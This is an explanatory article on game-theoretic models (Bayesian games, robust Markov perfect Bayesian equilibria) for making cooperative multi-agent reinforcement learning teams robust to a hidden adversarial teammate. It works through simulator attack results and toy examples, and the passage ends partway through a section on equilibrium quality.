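# Bayesian games and Markov perfect equilibria for multi-agent learning when some teammates may be adversarial

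## Why is a team hard to protect when any member may be the adversary?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents (robots, vehicles, characters in a simulator) learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. In the cooperative form, all the agents earn the same reward, and researchers have proposed it for robot swarms, traffic lights and power grids. Training normally assumes that every member of the team will keep doing what it learned. That assumption fails when a member malfunctions or an attacker takes control of it, and the rest of the team may be unable to tell which member has changed. One response, borrowed from game theory, is to treat "cooperative" and "adversarial" as hidden types. Each agent forms beliefs about its teammates' types, and the goal is to find policies that are optimal given those beliefs.

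*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports an example from the combat game StarCraft II. Squads of four marines were trained to beat three enemy marines, then one of the four was put under the control of an adversary trained to make the squad lose. The remaining three should still have been an even match for the enemy, but squads trained with two older methods were not. The compromised marine walked away and drew two companions after it, leaving the last one alone against three enemies. A squad trained differently failed in another way. The compromised marine advanced, and two marines at half health fell back as if an ally were coming to cover them. Their retreat exposed a weaker companion, which the enemy eliminated at once.

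If the marine had simply stopped, the other three could have excluded it from their plans and fought without it. In the harder case, which computer scientists call a Byzantine failure, an unknown member keeps acting, possibly in the most harmful way available to it. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, stress that such a member still appears functional. They add that filtering out corrupted messages, the standard defence in distributed computing, is not enough here because the harm comes from the action itself. Filtering messages cannot undo the change to the battlefield once the marine has moved.

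A known opponent is also easier to defend against. Against an enemy marine, a defender (an uncompromised agent that follows the trained policy) can devote every decision to limiting the damage. When a teammate that may be a traitor moves forward, the defender has reason to coordinate with it if it is loyal and to ignore it if it is not. A traitor can mislead defenders that trust everyone, but if they trust no one, they give up the covering moves and concentrated fire that make a squad stronger than four separate marines.

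### What a team learns

The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, written ⟨N, S, Ω, O, A, P, R, γ⟩. N is the set of agents and S is the set of possible world states. At each step, the function O gives every agent an observation from the set Ω, which usually reveals only part of the state. A is the set of joint actions, each made up of one action per agent. P gives the probability of each next state, and R is the reward that all agents share. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. Two robots carrying a table down a corridor fit this model because each has a camera at its own end, neither sees the whole table, and both receive the reward when the table reaches the right room.

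A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to an agent's actions, given its history of observations and past actions. The agent needs this history because a single observation does not reveal the full state; a robot that saw a step in the floor ten seconds ago should still allow for it. The discounted return of an episode is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t, and the team tries to maximize its expected value. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onward when the agents follow given policies. If γ is 0.9 and the only reward is 10 for stepping through a door, the state with the robot at the door has value 10, and the state with the robot one step further back has value 9. In general, the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, a relation called the Bellman equation.

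Many algorithms in this literature are actor-critic methods, which train two functions together. The critic estimates values. After each step, it adjusts its parameters to bring its estimate for the previous state closer to the reward received plus γ times its estimate for the new state. The actor is the policy. It moves its parameters along the gradient of log π(a | H), the log-probability of taking action a after history H, multiplied by the critic's estimate of how much better a was than the policy's average. Actions that beat the average become more likely. In team training, the critic may use the full state and everyone's actions because it runs only in the simulator, but each actor must use only its own agent's history because the agent will have nothing else when deployed. MAPPO, a widely used method of this kind, also limits how far the policy can move in one update.

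### One bad member is enough

When agents have different rewards, the model becomes a stochastic game, also called a Markov game. It has states, actions, transition probabilities and a discount factor as before, but each player i has its own reward function rᵢ. Two robots competing for one charger play such a game, with their positions and battery levels as the state.

A best response is a policy that earns a player the highest value available against the given policies of the others. If one robot always passes an oncoming robot on its left, the other's best response is to do the same. Neyman notes in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* that once all other players in a stochastic game have fixed policies that depend only on the state, the remaining player faces an ordinary one-player decision problem, because the others behave like part of the environment. This favours the attacker,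 because developers usually freeze a policy before they deploy it, and an attacker can then use standard reinforcement learning to train a best response against it. Li and colleagues use the same reduction to prove that a worst-case adversary exists for any fixed team policy.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gave the first striking demonstrations, in two-player games between simulated robots. In one, a humanoid runner must get past a humanoid blocker. The runner had been trained in earlier work against many versions of its opponent, and a normal blocker stopped it 47% of the time. The researchers trained a new blocker against this runner, which no longer learned. They had access only to the runner's actions and used less than 3% as many training steps as the runner had. The new blocker won 86% of the games without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in contorted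 positions, and the runner stumbled.

The adversarial blocker won by taking body positions that, once the runner observed them, led the runner's policy into bad actions. When the runner could not see the blocker's position, it won 99% of the games, so the blocker had not been winning by physical obstruction. Strangeness alone does not explain the blocker's wins either, since a blocker that exerted no force won less than 1% of the time. Further training against this adversary protected the runner from it, but a second round of the attack found another adversary that worked.

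That runner faced a declared opponent, whereas Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) studied attacks on a team in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, to their knowledge for the first time. Their attacker could alter what one team member observed but could not control its actions directly. The attacker first used reinforcement learning to find which actions by that member would most reduce the team's long-run reward, then made small changes to the member's observations to lead it to take those actions. The changes added up to 8.3 on average, spread over 96 input numbers that each range from −1 to 1. The team's reward in StarCraft II fell from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9% to 0%. Cruder choices of target action, such as random actions or the action the member rated lowest, did only limited harm. Lin and colleagues suspect that cooperation is part of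 the weakness, because agents that have learned to rely on each other lose more when one of them goes wrong. The results are consistent with that hypothesis but don't isolate the effect of cooperation.

Newer training methods have not removed the problem. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) reports tests of a five-member StarCraft team trained with plain MAPPO. The team won 96% of its games without an adversary, but none when either of the two most severe of four adversaries controlled one member. A ten-member team in another scenario still won 40% and 55% of its games against the corresponding adversaries. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) reports a similar pattern for an attack on a single agent, which cut win rates to 0% in the environments with fewer than ten agents.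 Larger teams can probably tolerate one compromised member better, although these scenarios differ in more than size. All of this evidence comes from simulators.

### Equilibrium, on and off the expected path

A defence must still work after the opponent responds to it, so studying defences requires notions of equilibrium. Suppose two robots stand at a heavy crate. Robot 1 can try to lift it with robot 2 or carry a small box alone. Robot 2 can lift or let go. The team earns 10 if both robots lift the crate, 0 if the crate is dropped, and 4 if robot 1 carries the small box, whatever robot 2 does.

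A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others. If both robots want the team to do well, "both lift" and "robot 1 takes the box, robot 2 lets go" are both equilibria. In the second, robot 1 would drop the crate if it switched to lifting, and robot 2 would gain nothing by lifting alone. Equilibrium rules out improvements that one player can make by itself, but it does not guarantee good teamwork.

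A max-min policy maximises the return a player is guaranteed however the others behave. Sun and Wang call this maximum the optimal security value. Robot 1's max-min policy is to take the box, which guarantees 4 points, but the team then forgoes 6 points whenever robot 2 is loyal.

In games that unfold over time, a Nash equilibrium depends only on the policies' return from the start of play, so it puts no constraint on what they prescribe in states that play never reaches. If two robots always use the north corridor, their instructions for the south corridor don't affect the return and could just as well be "stand still". If a compromised robot then pushes its partner into the south corridor, the partner will follow that instruction and stand still. Subgame perfection, which economists developed to exclude threats that nobody would carry out, requires the policies to form a Nash equilibrium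 after every possible history, not only the expected ones. This requirement is useful for a team with a traitor because the traitor has some control over which unexpected states the team will meet.

Markov perfect equilibrium adds that policies may depend only on the payoff-relevant state, meaning those facts about the past that still affect what the players can do or earn. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, state the condition as an inequality. Policies π form a Markov perfect equilibrium if, for every state s, every player i and every alternative policy π′ᵢ,

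Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ),

where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of the other players. The words "every state" carry the perfection. With a single state and γ = 0 the condition reduces to Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game.

Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* and proved that an equilibrium in state-dependent policies exists when two players have exactly opposed interests. Arlington Fink extended the result in 1964 to any number of players with arbitrary rewards. In both cases the modeller supplies the list of states. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, showed how to derive the states from the game itself by grouping histories after which every player faces the same decision problem. Deng and colleagues proved that computing even an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, and nobody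 knows an efficient general algorithm for that problem.

### Hidden types

A Markov policy depends only on the current state. If robot 2 dropped a crate an hour ago and the floor is now clear, the drop no longer matters. But if robot 1 is unsure whether robot 2 is an adversary, the drop is still relevant as evidence. Maskin and Tirole note that the right concept for players who are unsure of each other's preferences is a Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which players update their beliefs about one another from behaviour. Li and colleagues adopt a version that also guards against a worst-case adversary.

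The Bayesian part comes from John Harsanyi's 1967 work on games of incomplete information. A player who does not know an opponent's aims needs a belief about them, then a belief about the opponent's beliefs, and so on. Harsanyi avoided this infinite regress by adding a chance move at the start of the game, which draws a type for each player from a probability distribution that everyone knows. Each player learns only its own type. Players are then uncertain about the outcome of a chance event rather than the rules of the game, so they can reason with ordinary probability. Li and colleagues add types to a Dec-POMDP in the same way to get the BARDec-POMDP, in which an agent's hidden type marks it as cooperative or adversarial.

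In the crate example, suppose nature makes robot 2 adversarial with probability 0.3, and an adversarial robot 2 always lets go. Robot 1 can evaluate its options at three moments.

Ex ante, before anyone has learned anything, it has only this prior. If it must choose one action now, lifting earns 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, which is more than the box earns.

At the ex interim stage, robot 1 knows its own type and has watched robot 2 approach, but does not know robot 2's type. Suppose adversarial robots hesitate at the crate 80% of the time and cooperative ones 10% of the time. If robot 2 hesitates, Bayes' rule puts the posterior probability that it is adversarial at 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 0.77. Lifting is then worth only about 2.3, so robot 1 should take the box. Taking the box when robot 2 hesitates and lifting otherwise earns 7.54 on average.

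Ex post, when all types are known, robot 1 would lift if its teammate were cooperative and take the box if its teammate were adversarial, for an average payoff of 8.2.

The gap between 7 and 7.54 comes from using evidence, not from when the decision is made. Robot 1 could have chosen the rule "lift unless it hesitates" in advance and done just as well. An ex ante choice does worse when it has to ignore what the agent will later observe.

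The hesitation rates were assumptions, however, and an adversary chooses its own behaviour. If it learns never to hesitate, a hesitation proves that robot 2 is loyal, and the rule that earned 7.54 earns 6.58, less than lifting every time. Beliefs and policies depend on each other, so a solution has to specify both together, as a perfect Bayesian equilibrium does. In the definition that Kazari and Dán use, it consists of a policy for every type and a system of beliefs. Each policy must be optimal at every history given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. In one such equilibrium of the crate game, robot 1 always lifts, while an adversarial robot 2 approaches without hesitation and lets go. Robot 1 then puts the probability of an adversary at about 0.32 after a smooth approach and at zero after a hesitation, and lifting is the better choice in both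 cases.

Bayes' rule does not apply when a robot does something that none of its possible types would do. If neither type of robot 2 would ever leave the room, and robot 2 leaves, the formula divides zero by zero and the definition allows robot 1 to hold almost any belief. A learned adversary can cause such an event by steering play into unfamiliar states, and the defenders then respond based on whatever belief their training happened to give them.

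## How does a hidden adversary become a type chosen by nature?

The crate example had two robots and a single decision. For a team of any size that acts over many steps, Li and colleagues add two components to the Dec-POMDP. The resulting BARDec-POMDP, short for Bayesian Adversarial Robust Dec-POMDP, is written

⟨N, S, Θ, Ω, O, A, Pᵅ, P, R, γ⟩.

Θ is the set of possible type vectors. Each type vector θ has one entry θᵢ per agent, which is 0 if the agent is cooperative and 1 if it is adversarial. The action-perturbation probability Pᵅ describes how an adversary turns the agents' proposed actions into the actions they carry out. The other symbols keep their meaning. An ordinary Dec-POMDP is the special case in which (0, …, 0) is the only type vector.

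An episode begins with the draw of θ, which then stays the same until the end. At each step, every agent i adds its new observation to its history Hᵢ and proposes an action aᵢ from its cooperative policy πᵢ(· | Hᵢ). If θᵢ = 1, the adversary discards that proposal and substitutes an action from its own policy π̂ᵢ(· | Hᵢ, θ). The next state and the shared reward then follow from the executed actions ā. The replacement step has the formula

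Pᵅ(ā | a, π̂, θ) = ∏ᵢ [ θᵢ · π̂ᵢ(āᵢ | Hᵢ, θ) + (1 − θᵢ) · δ(āᵢ − aᵢ) ].

When the action set is finite, δ equals 1 if the executed action matches the proposal and 0 otherwise. Each agent contributes one bracket to the product, and the agent's type sets one of the bracket's two terms to zero.

Suppose three robots are moving a cart up a ramp. Each can push or brake, and nature has drawn the type vector (0, 1, 0), so robot 2 is adversarial. The cart climbs a metre with probability 0.9 if all three push and 0.3 if one of them brakes, and the team earns 1 for each metre. Under the cooperative policies, all three would push, but the adversary's policy for robot 2 is to brake with probability 0.8. The brackets for robots 1 and 3 therefore equal 1 for pushing and 0 for braking, while robot 2's equals 0.2 for pushing and 0.8 for braking. The robots execute (push, brake, push) with probability 0.8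 and (push, push, push) with probability 0.2, so the cart climbs a metre with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42.

For robots 1 and 3, the adversary has in effect become part of the ramp. When three robots propose to push, they now succeed 42% of the time instead of 90%. Li and colleagues generalize this by combining Pᵅ and P into a single transition rule from proposed actions to the next state. Uncertainty about a teammate then becomes uncertainty about the environment, which game theorists had already studied in robust stochastic games.

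Robot 1 does not see θ. In their experiments, Li and colleagues put probability 0.5 on nobody being compromised and divided the other half equally among the agents, which gives each robot here a one in six chance of being the adversary. If robot 1 knows that it is itself cooperative, it starts with 0.6 on a loyal team and 0.2 on each teammate being the adversary. It then observes only that the cart stalls. A stall has probability 0.1 if the team is loyal and 0.58 if either teammate is an adversary that behaves as above. By Bayes' rule, robot 1 should now put about 0.21 on a loyal team and 0.40 on each teammate being the adversary, so it has good reason to suspect a traitor but cannot tell which teammate it is.

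### Nature or the attacker?

The probabilities in that calculation came from a prior p(θ), which is missing from the tuple and appears only in the definition of equilibrium and the training algorithm. Li and colleagues' threat model also conflicts with treating θ as a chance move, because it allows the attacker to select θ at the start of the episode.

If hardware faults strike robots at random, p(θ) is a real frequency that engineers could estimate, but if an attacker picks the target, p(θ) is a set of weights the designer assigns to the possible cases. An attacker who knows that the team relies on robot 2 for steering would choose robot 2 every time, whereas training under the prior above gives that case a weight of one sixth. The paper's tests do not settle how much this matters, because Li and colleagues attacked every agent in turn and pooled the results, so each victim counted equally.

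The early controversy over Harsanyi's Bayesian games centred on the assumption that players know the true distribution of types in advance, according to a conversation with the game theorist Reinhard Selten recounted in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015).

### What the threat model assumes

For convenience, Li and colleagues let the adversary control only one agent per episode, and they describe attacks on several agents as a straightforward extension. Kazari and Dán likewise assume a single victim "for ease of notation". The formulas carry over to several adversaries, but the number of type vectors grows quickly. A team of ten has 11 type vectors with at most one adversary and 1,024 with any number.

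The adversary's policy depends on the entire type vector, while each defender has to guess its teammates' types. Knowing the full vector gives a single adversary no extra information, since an agent that knows it is the only adversary also knows that everyone else is loyal. It becomes an advantage when there are two or more adversaries, because each one can then identify the others.

The theory requires the type to stay fixed during the episode. In the standard method, an agent judges a candidate type by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each of the teammate's actions so far. That product makes sense only if one type produced all of those actions. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (2019) proves that the method leads to correct predictions when types are fixed and the prior does not exclude the true one. It also gives a counterexample for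 types that change. Suppose a teammate has one type that always plays A and another that always plays B, and nature redraws the type at every step with equal odds. Once both actions have occurred, the product is zero for both types and the agent has no usable belief.

An adversary with a fixed type can still change its behavior during an episode. Its policy can depend on history, so it can copy the cooperative policy for fifty steps and then turn hostile. To the defenders, this looks the same as an attacker hijacking the robot at step fifty. Fixing the type does exclude an attacker that moves from robot 2 to robot 3 mid-episode.

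The parameters of the defenders' policies and of the network that estimates their beliefs stay fixed after training, including during an attack. The defenders' behaviour can still change as new observations update their beliefs. The existence result for worst-case adversaries depends on the parameters being fixed. The restriction to local observations after deployment makes the model more realistic but the mathematics harder. Kazari and Dán, for example, assume observable states in several of their propositions.

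The timing of the replacement also matters. In the BARDec-POMDP, the adversary and the defenders act simultaneously, so the adversary chooses without seeing the others' actions. In Sun and Wang's model, a central controller announces a planned joint action, and a hidden group of compromised agents sees the whole plan before replacing its own actions. The group stays the same across all episodes, and the controller has no prior over who belongs to it.

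An attacker can do more damage if it sees the team's choice before making its own. Suppose a defender and a compromised robot each choose the left or the right door, and the team earns 1 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. If they choose simultaneously, the defender can secure 0.5 on average by picking at random. If the compromised robot sees the defender's choice first, it always takes the other door and the team gets nothing. Sun and Wang prove more generally that when an attacker sees the plan, and so can prepare a separate response to every planned action, the team loses nothing by using a deterministic policy. Against an attacker that cannot see the plan, the team may need to randomise, so results for one kind of attacker don't automatically carry over to the other.

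Finally, the simulator restricts the adversary in ways that would not protect real robots. Li and colleagues let the adversary choose any action, but the StarCraft environment prevents a compromised marine from shooting its own side. They also switched off collisions in a food-gathering game, because an adversary could otherwise have blocked its teammates and deadlocked the game.

### Why a worst case exists

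The model relies on a worst-case adversary, a policy for the compromised agent that minimises the team's return against the defenders' fixed policies. Li and colleagues prove that such an adversary exists (Proposition 2.1) by considering three cases. With no compromised agent, there is nothing to prove. With one, the game reduces to a one-player problem, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is the one-agent version of the Dec-POMDP. With several, the adversaries form a team with a shared goal and face a Dec-POMDP. Earlier work had shown that optimal policies exist for both kinds of problem.

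Kazari and Dán write out the single-adversary case for observable states. If agent v is the victim and π₋ᵥ stands for the fixed policies of the others, the adversary's reward and transition probabilities are

R̄(s, aᵥ) = −Σ π₋ᵥ(a₋ᵥ | s) · R(s, aᵥ, a₋ᵥ)

P̄(s′ | s, aᵥ) = Σ π₋ᵥ(a₋ᵥ | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵥ, a₋ᵥ),

where both sums run over the other agents' actions a₋ᵥ. On the ramp, if robots 1 and 3 are sure to push, the adversary expects −0.3 from braking and −0.9 from pushing. Braking is better for it at this step. But if a stall would lead the other two to switch to a method that works without robot 2, the adversary may do more damage by pushing now and braking near the top. When the defenders remember the past in this way, the state of the adversary's problem has to include their histories as well as the position of the cart.

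A single adversary facing defenders with fixed policies also never needs to randomise, because its decision problem is a POMDP of a kind that always has a deterministic optimal policy. Braking with probability 0.8 could help it only against defenders that adjust to its policy, as they do in training.

The proposition guarantees that a worst case exists but doesn't show how to find it. In their tests, Li and colleagues trained attackers with PPO, the single-agent algorithm that MAPPO builds on. A team that withstands such an attacker has withstood the best attack PPO found, but a stronger one may exist.

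### One extra player

Kazari and Dán extend the model to several types of adversary and show that the resulting Bayesian game is equivalent to a game with one more player and no types in the usual sense. The state of the new game is a pair (s, θ) of the physical state and the type vector. The starting pair has probability μ(s) · p(θ), where μ is the distribution of initial physical states and p is the prior over type vectors. The physical state then changes according to P, while the type vector stays fixed. Each of the N agents observes its own entry of θ, and player N + 1 observes all of them. The original agents receive R and the new player receives −R.

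Player N + 1 controls whichever agent is compromised. In the cart example, this is player 4. The type vector (0, 1, 0) gives it control of robot 2, whose own choices then have no effect. If the next episode begins with (0, 0, 1), the same player controls robot 3. When all the entries are 0, it controls none of the robots.

This reformulation carries out Harsanyi's step in full and stores the outcome of the chance move as a hidden part of the state. A type here records who controls an agent. Robot 2 still has its cooperative policy, but that policy no longer controls it. The reformulation is useful because researchers had already studied contests between a team and one opponent with exactly opposed rewards, called adversarial team Markov games, although here the players see only part of the state. Kazari and Dán take their training scheme from that work.

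### Types in ad hoc teamwork

Researchers in multi-agent learning had earlier used hidden types to study cooperation. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork as the problem of building an agent that can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without joint training or agreed protocols. For example, a footballer who joins a match among strangers has to work out quickly who passes and who shoots.

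*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) models this as a stochastic Bayesian game, which combines Harsanyi's types with Shapley's states. Nature draws the players' private types at each step rather than only at the start. The players choose actions based on the history and their types and receive payoffs that may also depend on type, and the game moves to a new state. A type can be any programme that turns a history into action probabilities, including one that learns. The fixed types of the BARDec-POMDP correspond to a special case. Later researchers extended the model to teams whose members come and go, according to *Shapley Machine* (2025).

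Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's algorithm, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), controls one player. The designer supplies a list of candidate types, and HBA computes a posterior over them from the observed actions and plans the action with the highest expected long-term payoff. They tested it in a game where players gather food on a grid. One type of player heads for the nearest food, another for the food closest to the centre of the group. In one test, two of the three players each had a 20% chance of being "defective", meaning they switched type at random every 10 to 30 steps. Two versions of HBA were over 100% and 200% more efficient than three other learning algorithms, even though their lists contained none of the true types. Defective players behaved erratically, but they kept collecting food and never tried to make the others fail.

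Research on ad hoc teamwork generally assumes this kind of goodwill. Mirsky and colleagues include it in their definition of the problem, which lets teammates have their own goals as long as these don't conflict with the common task. Most work goes further and gives all teammates the same reward, according to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026). Li and colleagues say their adversary's conflicting goals set their work apart. The stochastic Bayesian game does not require goodwill, however. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also had HBA play rock-paper-scissors, where one side's gain is the other's loss, against visitors to a science exhibition. HBA won significantly more often than the visitors did.

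HBA and the BARDec-POMDP differ more deeply in where a type's behaviour comes from. In HBA, the designer specifies every type in advance, so the algorithm can calculate how probable a teammate's actions are under each one. In the BARDec-POMDP, an agent of type 1 follows whatever policy does the most harm to the current defenders. When the defenders change their policy, the adversary's best policy can change too, and with it the behaviour that might have revealed the adversary to them.

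## What is the equilibrium, and why act on current beliefs?

A solution to the BARDec-POMDP must specify both the defenders' policies and the adversary's. Li and colleagues define two versions of such a solution, each called a robust Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium, where "robust" refers to the worst-case adversary.

In the ex ante version (Definition 2.1), the cooperative policies π and the adversarial policies π̂ must attain, for every state s and history H,

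max over π(· | H) of E[ min over π̂(· | H, θ) of V_θ(s) ], with θ weighted by the prior p(θ).

In the ex interim version (Definition 2.2), they must attain

max over π(· | H, b) of E[ min over π̂(· | H, θ) of V_θ(s) ], with θ weighted by the posterior p(θ | H).

V_θ(s) is the team's expected discounted return from state s when the type vector is θ, and b stands for the agents' beliefs.

Both formulas are easiest to read from the inside out. The minimum means that, for each type vector, such as the one in which only robot 2 is adversarial, the adversary knows θ and the defenders' policies and chooses the response that minimizes the team's return. The expectation E averages these worst cases, weighted by the probability of each type vector. The maximum means that the defenders choose the policies that maximize this average.

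Because the expectation lies outside the minimum, the defenders assume the worst about what an adversary would do, but use probabilities for whether they have one. If the minimum also ran over θ, these probabilities would drop out, and the defenders would prepare for the most damaging type vector, however unlikely it was. In the crate game, robot 1 would then always take the small box for 4 points, although lifting earns 7 on average.

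A defender does not see the type vector θ, so its policy can depend only on its history H and, in the ex interim version, its belief b. The belief adds no information, because each agent computes it from its own history by Bayes' rule. The two versions differ in how they weight the possible type vectors. After watching a teammate misbehave, an ex interim agent gives more weight to the type vectors in which that teammate is an adversary, while an ex ante agent keeps using the prior.

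This meaning of "ex ante" is narrower than the usual one, which also allows advance plans that react to evidence, like the hesitation rule in the crate game. Li and colleagues compare agents that use evidence about types with agents that ignore it. They prove that agents that use the evidence have a long-run advantage if their beliefs converge to the truth.

### What is Markov about it?

The payoff-relevant state is the pair (s, θ), and no defender observes all of it. A policy that takes the whole history as input is not Markov in Maskin and Tirole's sense, because two histories that leave the team in the same situation can lead to different actions.

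The underlying process is Markov because the next state depends only on the current state and the executed actions. Since θ also never changes, the value for a given θ satisfies a Bellman equation. The belief b covers only the types, so it can't replace the full hidden state as a belief does for a single agent with partial observations. A defender that puts probability 0.3 on robot 2 being an adversary still has to remember the step in the floor that it saw ten seconds ago, and that information is in H.

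*A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* (Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2015) argues that the original form of Markov perfect equilibrium does not suit games in which players hold different information, because each player must also form beliefs about what the others have observed. Li and colleagues' solution is closer to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a game with Markov dynamics than to a Markov perfect equilibrium in the original sense.

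### The two doors, with a hidden type

The door game from the previous section shows how a belief should affect an action. Suppose the robots choose simultaneously between doors A and B, and the team still earns 1 only if both choose the same door. Only robot 2 can be an adversary, and a loyal robot 2 always chooses A. Robot 1, the defender, chooses A with probability q.

With a loyal partner, the team earns q on average. An adversary knows q but not how the defender's random choice will turn out. It matches the defender with probability q if it takes A and 1 − q if it takes B, and it picks whichever is smaller. If the defender believes with probability p that its partner is an adversary, the expected payoff is

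(1 − p) · q + p · min(q, 1 − q).

For q below 1/2, this equals q, so the defender should raise q to at least 1/2. For q of at least 1/2, it equals p + (1 − 2p) · q, which rises with q if p is below 1/2 and falls if p is above 1/2. The defender should therefore always take A when its belief p is below 1/2 and toss a fair coin when p is above 1/2. At exactly p = 1/2, every q from 1/2 to 1 is equally good.

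If p is 0.25, always taking A earns 0.75 on average. A defender that knew its partner's type would take A with a loyal partner and toss the coin against an adversary, for an average of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If p is 0.6, a defender that doesn't know the type does best by tossing the coin, which earns 0.5, and knowing the type would raise this to 0.7. Knowing the type helps most at p = 1/2, where it would raise the average from 0.5 to 0.75.

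A defender rarely learns its teammate's type for certain, and weaker evidence is useful only if it can change the defender's action. Suppose p is 0.25 and both robots hear an alarm that sounds for 80% of adversaries and 20% of loyal robots. After an alarm, the defender's belief that its teammate is an adversary rises to about 0.57, so it tosses the coin. Without an alarm, it takes A. This raises its average payoff from 0.75 to 0.775. If the rates were 70% and 30%, an alarm would raise the belief only to about 0.44, so the defender would take A either way and still earn 0.75.

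Against a known adversary (p = 1), only a mixed policy is safe, because any fixed choice of door earns nothing, while flipping a coin guarantees 0.5. Li and colleagues point out that a team without adversaries always has an optimal deterministic policy, but that a robust equilibrium in deterministic policies may not exist.

The same thing happens at p = 0.6. If the defender takes A, the adversary takes B. The defender then does better with B, which matches 60% of the time, but the adversary responds with A, and the defender wants to return to A. No pair of deterministic choices is stable. In the mixed equilibrium, the defender tosses its coin and the adversary takes A one time in six. Counting the loyal cases, robot 2 then takes A with probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the defender cannot do better by switching doors. The adversary has to act like an ally some of the time because the defender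 could exploit it if it always took B.

### Why an equilibrium exists

Li and colleagues prove that both versions of the equilibrium exist if policies may be mixed (Proposition 2.2). They assume finite sets of agents, states, observations and actions, and a compact type space (any finite set is compact). They also assume stationary policies, which apply the same rule at every time step. The proof treats the adversary as part of the transition rule and extends a 2011 proof by Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall for robust stochastic games.

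The main tool is Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It applies to a closed, bounded and convex set X in Euclidean space, and a rule φ that assigns to each point of X a non-empty, closed and convex subset of X. If φ is upper semicontinuous, some point x belongs to its own set φ(x). In a game, x is a list of policies and φ(x) contains the best responses to them. If x belongs to φ(x), everyone is already playing a best response, so x is an equilibrium.

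Li and colleagues first show that the team's value is continuous, meaning that small changes in policies and beliefs change it only slightly. They bound this change by splitting it into a part due to the values and a part due to the beliefs. Neither part can be large, because bounded rewards and discounting keep all values finite. The same bound holds for every policy the adversary might use, so the value stays continuous after taking the minimum over those policies, and a best response therefore exists.

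The set of best responses is convex because, with the teammates' policies fixed, the worst-case value is concave in an agent's own policy. A concave function cannot have two separate peaks, so any mixture of two best responses is also a best response. In the door game with p = 0.6, for example, the value rises linearly in q to a peak at q = 1/2 and then falls linearly.

The last step is to show upper semicontinuity, which for these sets means that a limit of best responses is a best response to the limit of the policies. The door game shows why this is enough even though best responses can jump. The best q drops from 1 to 1/2 as the belief passes 1/2, but when the belief is exactly 1/2, every q from 1/2 to 1 is a best response. The same argument, with a belief that never changes, proves the ex ante case.

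The continuity proof needs more support at one step, where it treats the belief as a separate quantity that changes only slightly. Agents derive their beliefs from policies, and when an event has a probability near zero, a tiny change in policy can greatly change the belief that follows it. Suppose p is 0.25 and robots almost never stop in front of the doors. If adversaries stop with probability 4ε and loyal robots with probability ε, a stop raises the belief to 0.57 and the defender should toss its coin. If both stop with probability ε, the belief remains 0.25 and the defender should take A. As ε shrinks, the policies in the two cases become almost identical, but the beliefs after a stop are still 0.57 and 0.25. Li and colleagues do not address this discontinuity.

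*Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (Vasal, 2020) deals with the problem of Bayes' rule dividing by zero, for a different class of games. The proof first restricts the game to policies that give every action a probability of at least ε, which prevents this. It then finds an equilibrium of the restricted game and lets ε shrink to zero.

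The number of histories is another difficulty for Li and colleagues' proof. They state Kakutani's theorem for finite-dimensional Euclidean space, but a policy needs separate action probabilities for every history, and an episode without a last step has infinitely many histories. Limiting the length of episodes or the agents' memory would remove this difficulty. Vasal assumes a finite horizon and uses Glicksberg's fixed-point theorem, which also covers infinite-dimensional spaces.

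### What existence does not guarantee

An existence theorem does not establish how good the equilibrium is. Li and colleagues state that they require each agent to be optimal individually. Definitions 2.1 and 2.2 appear to maximise over the whole team's joint policy, but they write joint policies only to simplify the notation. Their proof also uses individual best responses.

A team can get stuck in a poor convention even when each agent is responding optimally to the others, as happened in the crate game. In the Hi-Lo game, which Karpus and Radzvilas discuss, two players each earn 2 if both choose Hi, 1 if both choose Lo, and nothing if they differ. If no agent can be compromised, both of Li and colleagues' definitions require only that each agent best-respond to the others, so both players choosing Lo satisfies them, even though each earns half of what they would if both chose Hi.

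An adversary can make matters worse, as in a three-penny game from Farina's (2021) lecture notes, *Correlated strategies and team coordination*. Two team members and an opponent each turn a penny to heads or tails without seeing the others' choices. The team earns 1 if all three pennies match and 0 otherwise. In BARDec-POMDP terms, this is a team of three in which everyone knows who the adversary is.

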